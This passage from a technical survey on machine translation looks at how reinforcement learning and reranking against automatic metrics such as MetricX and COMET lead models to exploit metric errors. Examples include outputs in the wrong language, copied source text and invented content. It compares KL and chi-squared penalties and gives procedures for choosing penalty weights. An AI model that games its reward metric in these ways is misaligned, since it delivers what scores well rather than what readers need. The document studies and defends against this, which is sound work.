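Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a different optimization method, which samples from p₀ and keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. This resembles best-of-N selection. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of p₀.

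However, the theorem doesn't explain what happened with MetricX, whose scores are limited to the range from −25 to 0 and so have no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the failure the theorem describes. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for dialogue and found mostly light ones. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found one that scored 2.24, against a base of 0.33, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. Producing it just 1% of the time would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. The KL penalty is very effective against gibberish like this, but writing every output in the wrong language added only 2.6 nats in the illustrative example.

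Kwa and colleagues prove that if the metric's error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality at the optimum grows without limit as β falls toward zero. Translation metrics don't meet the independence condition. MetricX makes its largest errors on bad outputs, namely those that are copied, padded or in the wrong language. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments with synthetic judges.

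### Loss of variety

A trained model can lose acceptable alternatives even when none of its outputs is wrong. Suppose p₀ translates "you" formally half the time and informally half the time, and the metric scores the formal version 0.02 points higher. Under the ratio formula for p\*, the formal version gets 60% of the probability at β = 0.05 and 98% at β = 0.005.

Equal scores don't restore variety either. If two good translations score the same but p₀ makes one a hundred times as likely as the other, p\* does too. GX-Chen and colleagues show that equal rewards, like weak regularization, tend to concentrate the optimum on one high-reward region, with either the forward or the reverse KL. They rescale the rewards so that every high-reward region gets substantial probability, and report more diverse outputs from language and molecule-generation models without a loss of quality.

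A KL penalty guarantees that p\* gives a positive probability to every output that p₀ can produce, but that probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the four-output example at β = 0.01, the adequate translation kept a probability of 0.01%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this guarantee that the penalty prevents collapse, which is correct in the sense that none of these outputs' probabilities reaches zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward. The KL term only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper instead divides each output's reward by the output's probability, which leads to a model that produces outputs in proportion to their reward.

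These remedies depend on an accurate reward. Sampling the four outputs in proportion to their metric scores would give the wrong-language output the highest probability, 30%, because it has the highest score. A developer who wants varied outputs but has a faulty metric still needs a way to exclude the bad ones.

Some models that reason before they translate have lost variety in that reasoning during training. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO and no prior examples of reasoning. Its reasoning soon shrank to under 100 tokens, and three stock sentences made up 73% of it in Chinese–English translation. This happened with and without the KL term.

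### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the χ² divergence, which averages p/p₀ instead of its logarithm, is better matched to the way metric errors spread. Moving from p₀ to p multiplies the weight of each output's error by p/p₀, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under p ≤ √(average of p/p₀ over p) × √(average squared error under p₀)

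The average under the first root is the χ² divergence plus 1, so limiting the χ² divergence limits how much worse the metric can get as the model moves. The KL divergence, however, can be small even when p/p₀ is very large on a few outputs.

With a KL penalty, the optimum p\* can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. Huang and colleagues' penalty, which combines χ² and KL, limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. For a metric from 0 to 1 at β = 0.05, the limit is about 21, compared with about 485 million with KL alone.

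With a pure χ² penalty, the optimal probability is p₀ · (r − λ) / 2β for outputs that score above a cutoff λ and zero for the rest. The cutoff is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this to the four outputs. In its lower half, the wrong-language output starts at a higher probability, 7.67%, and the others start proportionally lower.

| Wrong language under p₀ | β | Wrong language with a KL penalty | Wrong language with a χ² penalty |
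|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 96.4% | 0.8% |
| 7.67% | 0.05 | 52.6% | 18.3% |
| 7.67% | 0.01 | almost 100% | 48.7% |

Some of the difference comes from χ² being a stronger penalty at the same β, but χ² also produces fewer wrong-language outputs at the same KL divergence from p₀. Its optimum has 0.8% wrong-language outputs at a divergence of about 0.95 nats, while a KL penalty that allowed the same divergence would produce about 8%. The advantage shrinks when the fault is already common under p₀, because p/p₀ for the wrong-language output cannot exceed 1/0.0767, or about 13. A χ² penalty would probably have slowed the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw, but at β = 0.01 it might well not have prevented it.

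Huang and colleagues' variant of DPO replaces log(p/p₀) with p/p₀ + log(p/p₀). On long outputs, the p/p₀ term can become very large. If each of 30 tokens becomes twice as likely, the log-probability rises by 21 nats, but p/p₀ reaches a billion. The method therefore clips the resulting values. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a likelihood loss to DPO does not, in general, give the same protection as their method.

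The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts. There appear to be no published experiments with a χ² penalty on translation, so the evidence for its value there comes from theory and from results on other tasks. Lambert writes that KL is still the most popular choice in 2026 and that many other regularizers disappear by the next generation of models.

### Repairing the reward

WALAR, like He and colleagues' rule-based penalties, corrects the score rather than adjusting the distance from p₀. Other teams have corrected the score by adding a metric with different weaknesses. Ye and colleagues found that training on COMET or CometKiwi alone made BLEU fall rapidly, which they attributed to vague paraphrases and copied source words. When they trained on the sum of BLEU and COMET instead, both rose. A model trained on two metrics should improve on both, so this is limited evidence of better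 translation. Their main quality score averages BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, so it also overlaps with the reward. This summed reward also requires reference translations, which Liu and colleagues did not have.

Another approach is to keep retraining the metric, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) do in *RIVAL*. They trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it reached 99.5% accuracy. They then trained the weaker model on this reward using GRPO with a KL term. The reward kept rising, but according to GPT-4o as a judge, the gap to GPT-4o's translations first narrowed and then widened. The weaker model had started adding content with no basis in the source.

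Li and colleagues' explanation is that the reward model had only seen bad translations of the kind the original Qwen2.5-7B produced. In their method, they therefore retrain it each round on the current model's outputs, along with some from earlier rounds. The subtitle results were:

| Model | GPT-4o judge (average) | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
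| Round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

After two rounds, the model did better than with ordinary fine-tuning, but in the third round its score from the GPT-4o judge fell while its CometKiwi score still rose. An updated reward model can evidently still be exploited. GPT-4o is also not a neutral judge here, because its own translations were the target.

For news translation, the researchers had the reward model predict BLEU as well. With this combined reward, English–Chinese BLEU rose from 31.50 before training to 39.39 after three rounds. With the original reward, it ended at 30.14. But English–German, which was not part of the training, got worse in every round with the combined reward, falling from 27.23 BLEU to 25.25.

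Most repairs, like the rules of He and colleagues, cover only the faults someone has noticed. For example, WALAR's language check removed the copying but left the added content, so the researchers introduced word alignment. Word alignment gave high scores to source words copied into the translation, and the language detector often missed these mixed-language outputs, so they added a second detector. Retraining the reward model depends less on people noticing faults, but it too can address a new fault only after the translation model has produced it.

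A likelihood term also acts on faults that nobody has noticed, provided they are rare under p₀ and β is large enough to matter. It does little to stop common faults, but these are the easiest to find before training starts. Reading 300 samples from the starting model gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs 1% of the time. The developer can then add a check for the fault or fine-tune the starting model to make it rarer. Cutting the wrong-language rate from 7.67% to 0.5% before reinforcement learning would double the KL divergence incurred by that fault, from 2.6 to 5.3 nats.

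## Choosing the weight without relying on the optimized metric

Developers usually set a penalty weight such as β by trying several values on held-out sentences and keeping the one with the best score. If that score comes from the metric the system optimizes, the tuning is circular. In reranking, no other weight can then beat β = 0 (no penalty).

### Why the optimized metric favours no penalty

At β = 0, reranking picks the candidate with the highest metric score for every sentence, so no other selection rule can get a higher average from the same pool. Cheng and colleagues generated pools of about 200 samples, in which the best CometKiwi score averaged 0.8216, compared with 0.754 for beam search. Adding log-probability to the selection rule could not have raised that 0.8216 average. Testing on new sentences doesn't avoid the problem, because the argument applies to each sentence separately.

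The selected candidate's metric score also never rises as β grows. Let a be the winner at β₁ and b the winner at a larger weight β₂. Each wins at its own weight, so

r(a) + β₁ log p₀(a) ≥ r(b) + β₁ log p₀(b)

r(b) + β₂ log p₀(b) ≥ r(a) + β₂ log p₀(a)

Adding the two lines gives (β₂ − β₁) · (log p₀(b) − log p₀(a)) ≥ 0, so b is at least as likely as a. The first line then implies r(a) ≥ r(b).

The same holds for a model trained to the optimum p\*. By the covariance formula given earlier, the derivative of its average score with respect to 1/β is the score's variance, which is never negative. In the four-output example, the variance is 0.00109 at β = 0.05. Lowering β to 0.04 raises 1/β from 20 to 25, which should raise the average score by about 5 × 0.00109 = 0.005, and it does rise from 0.841 to 0.846. The average stops rising only when all the outputs that the model still produces have the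 same score.

The optimized metric can peak at a positive β because real training runs may stop short of the optimum or become unstable. That β is not necessarily safe. In Yang and colleagues' DPO experiment, BLEURT peaked at β = 0.3, where COMET was already lower than before training.

### Tuning toward a related metric

A milder form of circular tuning uses a reference-based metric to set the weights of related QE metrics, as Fernandes and colleagues did when they used MERT to tune a reranker toward COMET. The reference adds information that the QE metrics lack, so this tuning can select a positive β, but that β still tends to be too small if the reference-based and QE metrics share errors.

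Suppose the related metric equals true quality plus an error that it shares with the optimized metric. As 1/β grows, its average changes at the rate

covariance of quality and r + covariance of the shared error and r

Tuning stops where this sum is zero. If outputs with a high r also tend to have a large shared error, the second term is positive at that point, so the first is negative and quality is already falling.

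In the four-output example, let the related metric score three outputs at their true quality but give the wrong-language output 0.85 instead of 0.30. The choices are then:

| Signal for choosing β | Chosen β | Wrong language | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | about 0.04 | 2.3% | 0.860 |
| Related metric | about 0.022 | 15% | 0.800 |
| Optimized metric | as small as possible | nearly 100% | 0.30 |

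The related metric is wrong about only one output, but using it to choose the weight loses most of the possible gain over the starting model's 0.790.

### Distortion spreads to other metrics

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for cases where the same or related metrics guide both development and evaluation. They tested it with MBR decoding. The translation model was Tower-v2 with 7 billion parameters, and each pool had 20 candidates. For English–Chinese, measuring the similarity between candidates with COMET or BLEURT gave these results:

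| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

A developer would see an improvement from either method if they held out CometKiwi or xCOMET, but a loss of 3.5 to 5.3 points if they held out BLEU or chrF. They couldn't tell from the averages which result is right.

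Pombal and colleagues compared scores sentence by sentence. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. When they replaced greedy search with COMET-based MBR, the two metrics agreed for about 63%, and many more sentences gained on COMET while losing on chrF. Sentences whose chrF did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. MBR with BLEURT also inflated COMET, but less. Comparison with human scores from WMT 2024 showed a similar distortion for a system that had used COMET in decoding.

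LLM judges have the same problem. When the researchers ran MBR for Chinese–English with either Prometheus 2 or InstructScore, the scores from both judges improved, but COMET and chrF fell.

To test whether a held-out metric solves the problem, they compared the COMET-decoded system with its competitors at WMT 2024, which had human rankings for 11 language pairs. The scores below are soft pairwise accuracies, which reach 1 when a metric ranks every pair of systems as people do and with the same statistical confidence.

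| Metric | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, used in decoding | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

No single held-out metric did better than COMET, and chrF did much worse. Comparing systems is harder than choosing β in one respect, because systems differ in style as well as quality. But settings of β can differ by less than whole systems do, so the accuracies don't transfer directly to choosing β.

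MintAdjust, the researchers' own correction, is trained to predict COMET scores from the other metrics, using translations that the system made without COMET. The predicted score then replaces the actual COMET score on the optimized outputs. The gain in the table is small. One variant reached 0.866 over all comparisons, but it was the best of 18 variants scored on the same test data, so some of that gain may be luck. A developer could use the idea to choose β by fitting the predictor on the starting model's outputs and watching the gap between actual and predicted scores as β falls, although this gap would not reveal errors that all the metrics share.

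### Human ratings of metric-selected translations

The most direct evidence on held-out metrics comes from *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024). They sampled 128 translations of each source sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many metrics, by MBR or by QE score. For each of six language pairs, raters marked errors in the translations of 400 source segments under the MQM scheme. Each segment's translations were all rated by the same person, so differences in strictness between raters could not affect the comparison.

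Selection by a single metric generally did no better than greedy search. In four cases it did significantly worse, although other neural metrics had scored those translations significantly higher than greedy search. The result of such a check can depend on which metric a developer holds out. Averaged over 14 language pairs, QE selection with MetricX-QE raised the largest xCOMET model's score from 82.3 to 84.4 but lowered COMET from 85.2 to 84.4 and BLEURT from 77.3 to 75.6. People rated these translations below those of greedy search.

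Choosing a metric from a different family doesn't guarantee different errors. One Chinese sentence said that a seller had not shipped an item yet and could do so in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET belong to different families, but MBR with each of them selected a translation that said the seller did not have the item in stock. This error lowered the human accuracy score by 10 points. Both metrics scored the translation above the greedy one. COMET and CometKiwi scored it below the greedy one, even though they belong to the same family as xCOMET.

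Kovacs and colleagues got better results from ensembles. The best one ranked the candidates by each of several metrics and picked the candidate with the lowest average rank. Raters scored its translations significantly better than those from greedy search. But each metric added to the ensemble leaves a developer with one fewer held-out metric for choosing β.

Metric scores also correlated only weakly with human scores of individual translations. Kendall's tau for the neural metrics ranged from 0.03 to 0.34, depending on the metric and language pair. Most of these translations had been selected using metrics, so the correlations might be higher on ordinary outputs. Averaging over more sentences reduces a metric's random error but not any bias toward metric-selected outputs. The human scores also contain some noise, since only one person rated each translation.

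### References decide what BLEU rewards

BLEU and chrF have no trained parameters, so they can't inherit errors from human ratings, but their scores depend on the references. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* tested how much this matters for system development. The researchers built two English–German systems from the same design options, taken from the winning WMT 2019 entry. They chose the options for one system by BLEU against ordinary references, and for the other by BLEU against references that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible. Both systems reranked 50 candidates with weights fitted by MERT. The researchers made all the choices on the 2018 test set and compared the final systems on the 2019 one.

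| | Tuned on ordinary references | Tuned on paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ordinary references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality rating, 0–6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

Linguists rated 1,000 sentences and clearly favoured the system that scored 5 points lower on ordinary BLEU. Human translators often follow the structure of the source, so ordinary references reward literal translations. The system with the higher BLEU score translated "Tomorrow's a different beast" word for word, while the one the linguists favoured wrote the German for "tomorrow everything is different".

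The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reranking weights, because the two systems also used different candidates. The first system's candidates came from an ensemble of four models. The second's came from a single model, because the ensemble had raised ordinary BLEU but lowered BLEU against paraphrased references. Reranking toward paraphrased references gained 0.9 BLEU points on the 2018 data used to fit the weights, but only 0.1 on the 2019 data. With 23 weights to fit, some of the 2018 gain was probably overfitting. A single β is less prone to overfitting, but it still needs a separate test set.

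A starting model tends to assign high probability to literal, common wording, so choosing β by BLEU against ordinary references may well give a value that is too large. Liu and colleagues ran a similar risk when they used spBLEU to choose the weight of their word-alignment score, though they avoided the errors that neural metrics share.

### What each signal catches, misses and costs

| Signal | Catches | Misses | Cost |
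|---|---|---|---|
| Learned metric from another family | Errors specific to the optimized metric | Errors that both metrics make | Computation, and often reference translations |
| Lexical metric | Wrong language, copying, repetition, large additions | Small changes of meaning; it also penalizes good rewording | Reference translations, ideally paraphrased |
| LLM judge | Many errors of meaning, and some failures that learned metrics overlook | Errors that similar language models make | One model call per translation |
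| Human ratings at a few values of β | Most errors that readers would notice | Rare failures, unless the sample is large | 1,200 ratings for three settings and 400 sentences |
| Limits on wrong-language and length errors | The failures they define, even at low rates | Fluent text of normal length with the wrong meaning | Very little, since source text is enough |
| KL budget fixed in advance | Large movement away from p₀ | Faults already common under p₀ | Log-probabilities, plus earlier evidence for the number |

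Pombal and colleagues point out that an LLM judge may also favour outputs from its own model family. Such a judge is a poor choice for selecting β when the translation model comes from the same developer or was trained on that judge's outputs.

The error limits are useful even alongside a good held-out metric. For one English sentence that needed a Chinese translation, Liu and colleagues found that xCOMET scored a Korean translation 97.90 and a Chinese one with invented content 81.06. Their reward metric, MetricX, also scored the Korean translation highly, so using xCOMET as the held-out metric would not have exposed the error. A language detector takes little compute and catches most outputs in the wrong language.

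With a KL budget, the developer can tune the weight without judging quality. This avoids circularity unless the developer picked the budget because an earlier run at that divergence scored well on the optimized metric. The best source for the budget would be an earlier run with the same model and method, judged by people, since a budget that suits reranking may not suit reinforcement learning.

### Setting the strength from trusted judgements

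A small set of trusted scores can determine how strongly to optimize without a separate human evaluation of every setting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It needs outputs that have both a metric score and a trusted score, and works in three steps:

1. It replaces each metric score with its rank u among the starting model's outputs, from 0 to 1.
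2. For any given strength, it computes how often the selection method would return an output of each rank. For best-of-N, the density at rank u is N · u^(N−1), as in the derivation of the best-of-N bound.
3. It weights the trusted scores by these densities and finds the strength at which the weighted average stops rising.

Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. Its stopping point is where the trusted score and u have zero covariance.

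A developer could use the same reweighting to choose β. People would rate samples from p₀, and the developer would weight each rating by exp(r/β) and compute the weighted average for each candidate β. With enough samples from the four-output example, this would recover the true quality curve and its peak near β = 0.04.

This method needs many samples. The wrong-language output has a probability of 0.1% under p₀, so a set of 500 rated samples has only a 39% chance of containing it. In the other 61% of cases, estimated quality keeps rising toward 0.90 as β approaches zero, and the method leads to no penalty. Rating outputs that the system selects at several values of β is safer, because readers would see those outputs.

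HedgeTune's experiments had plenty of data. One used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, with a reward model providing the trusted scores. Another used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and the researchers made the metric wrong about the top-scoring ones. When it was wrong about 5% of them, soft best-of-N at the tuned strength earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N, starting from pools of about 50. Neither experiment involved translation or new human ratings.

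With selection methods of this kind, average true quality can have more than one turning point as the strength grows, although the paper claims it has at most one. Suppose there are four types of output, with metric scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true qualities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. Their probabilities under p₀ are about 99%, 1%, one in a million and one in a trillion. Average quality under p\* then rises from 0.60 to 0.82 at 1/β = 7, falls to 0.40 at 1/β = 11.5 and reaches 0.90 at 1/β = 20. The claim holds when quality simply rises and then falls as the metric score increases. A developer should plot the whole curve instead of searching for a single stopping point.

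### A procedure with separate data and metrics

The following procedure keeps optimizing, choosing β and reporting apart:

1. Assign one metric to optimization, a second to choosing β and a third to the final report. Avoid close relatives, and check that the metrics sometimes disagree on the starting model's outputs.
2. Divide the data into an optimization set, a selection set and a test set. Keep sentences from the same document together. A reranker with fixed QE metrics doesn't need an optimization set.
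3. Measure the starting model's rates of wrong-language, length and repetition errors, and set limits before looking at any optimized outputs.
4. Run the system at several values of β, each about twice the last, and at β = 0. For training, record the KL divergence as well.
5. Discard every setting that exceeds a limit.
6. Choose among the rest by the second metric. If two settings are too close to separate statistically, take the larger β.
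7. Have people rate the chosen setting and its nearest remaining neighbour without knowing which is which. One person should rate both versions of a sentence. Switch to the neighbour only if it is clearly better.
8. Fix β, then evaluate the test set once with the third metric and new human ratings.

The test set matters because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five settings were equally good and their scores had independent standard errors of 0.3 points, the best score would exceed the true value by 0.35 points on average. The excess is smaller when every setting is scored on the same sentences, because the errors are then correlated.

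### Five weights compared

In this invented example, a developer reranks 100 candidates per sentence by a QE metric plus β times the summed log-probability. The held-out metric scores 2,000 sentences that have references. The error checks need no references, so they cover 20,000.

| β | Optimized metric | Held-out metric | Wrong language | Length outside normal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 0.790 | 76.2 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
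| 0 | 0.842 | 78.1 | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 0.838 | 78.9 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.833 | 78.7 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.02 | 0.822 | 78.0 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.809 | 76.9 | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The optimized metric is necessarily best at β = 0. The held-out metric is best at 0.005, and error rates are lowest at 0.02. Length errors rise again at 0.05 because a large weight on summed log-probability favours short outputs.

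The developer had set limits of 0.5% for wrong-language outputs and 1.5% for length errors. Only the weights 0.01 and 0.02 meet both, and the held-out metric is 0.7 points higher at 0.01. Raters then score 400 sentences at each weight on a 0–100 scale, and 0.01 averages 0.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.7. The developer keeps 0.01 because the ratings give no reason to switch to 0.02.

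Raising the weight from 0.005 to 0.01 lowers the held-out metric by 0.2 points and cuts the number of wrong-language outputs from 180 to 60 in 20,000. A change this rare barely affects the average score. Even if each wrong-language output lost 30 points on the held-out metric, the extra 0.6% of such outputs at the lower weight would reduce the average by only 0.18 points, which better scores on other sentences can easily offset.

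### What stays circular

Using a different neural metric for each of the three roles doesn't make the metrics independent. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX were all trained on WMT ratings, so they may all score a failure too highly if those ratings don't cover it. Tuning β on the second metric would then give too small a value, and checking with the third wouldn't reveal the error.

Adding metrics helps only with the errors they don't share. If each metric's error consists of a shared part with variance s² and a separate part with variance e², the average of k metrics has an error variance of

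s² + e²/k

When s² = e² = 1, the variance is 2 with one metric and 1.25 with four, and adding more metrics never brings it below 1.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest filling the gap in the training data by having people rate the outputs of metric-guided decoding and training a new metric on those ratings. They warn that this is expensive and that the new metric may not work for other translation models or for outputs selected by other metrics. The new metric would also need new ratings once developers started optimizing toward it. Gao and colleagues avoided these problems in their experiments by defining one reward model as the truth, but translation has no such model.

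Lexical metrics, error limits and a KL budget don't depend on WMT ratings. New human ratings can reveal failures that nobody thought to check for, but finding rarer failures takes a larger sample. A set of 400 rated translations has an 87% chance of containing a failure that affects 0.5% of outputs, but only a 33% chance of containing one that affects 0.1%.
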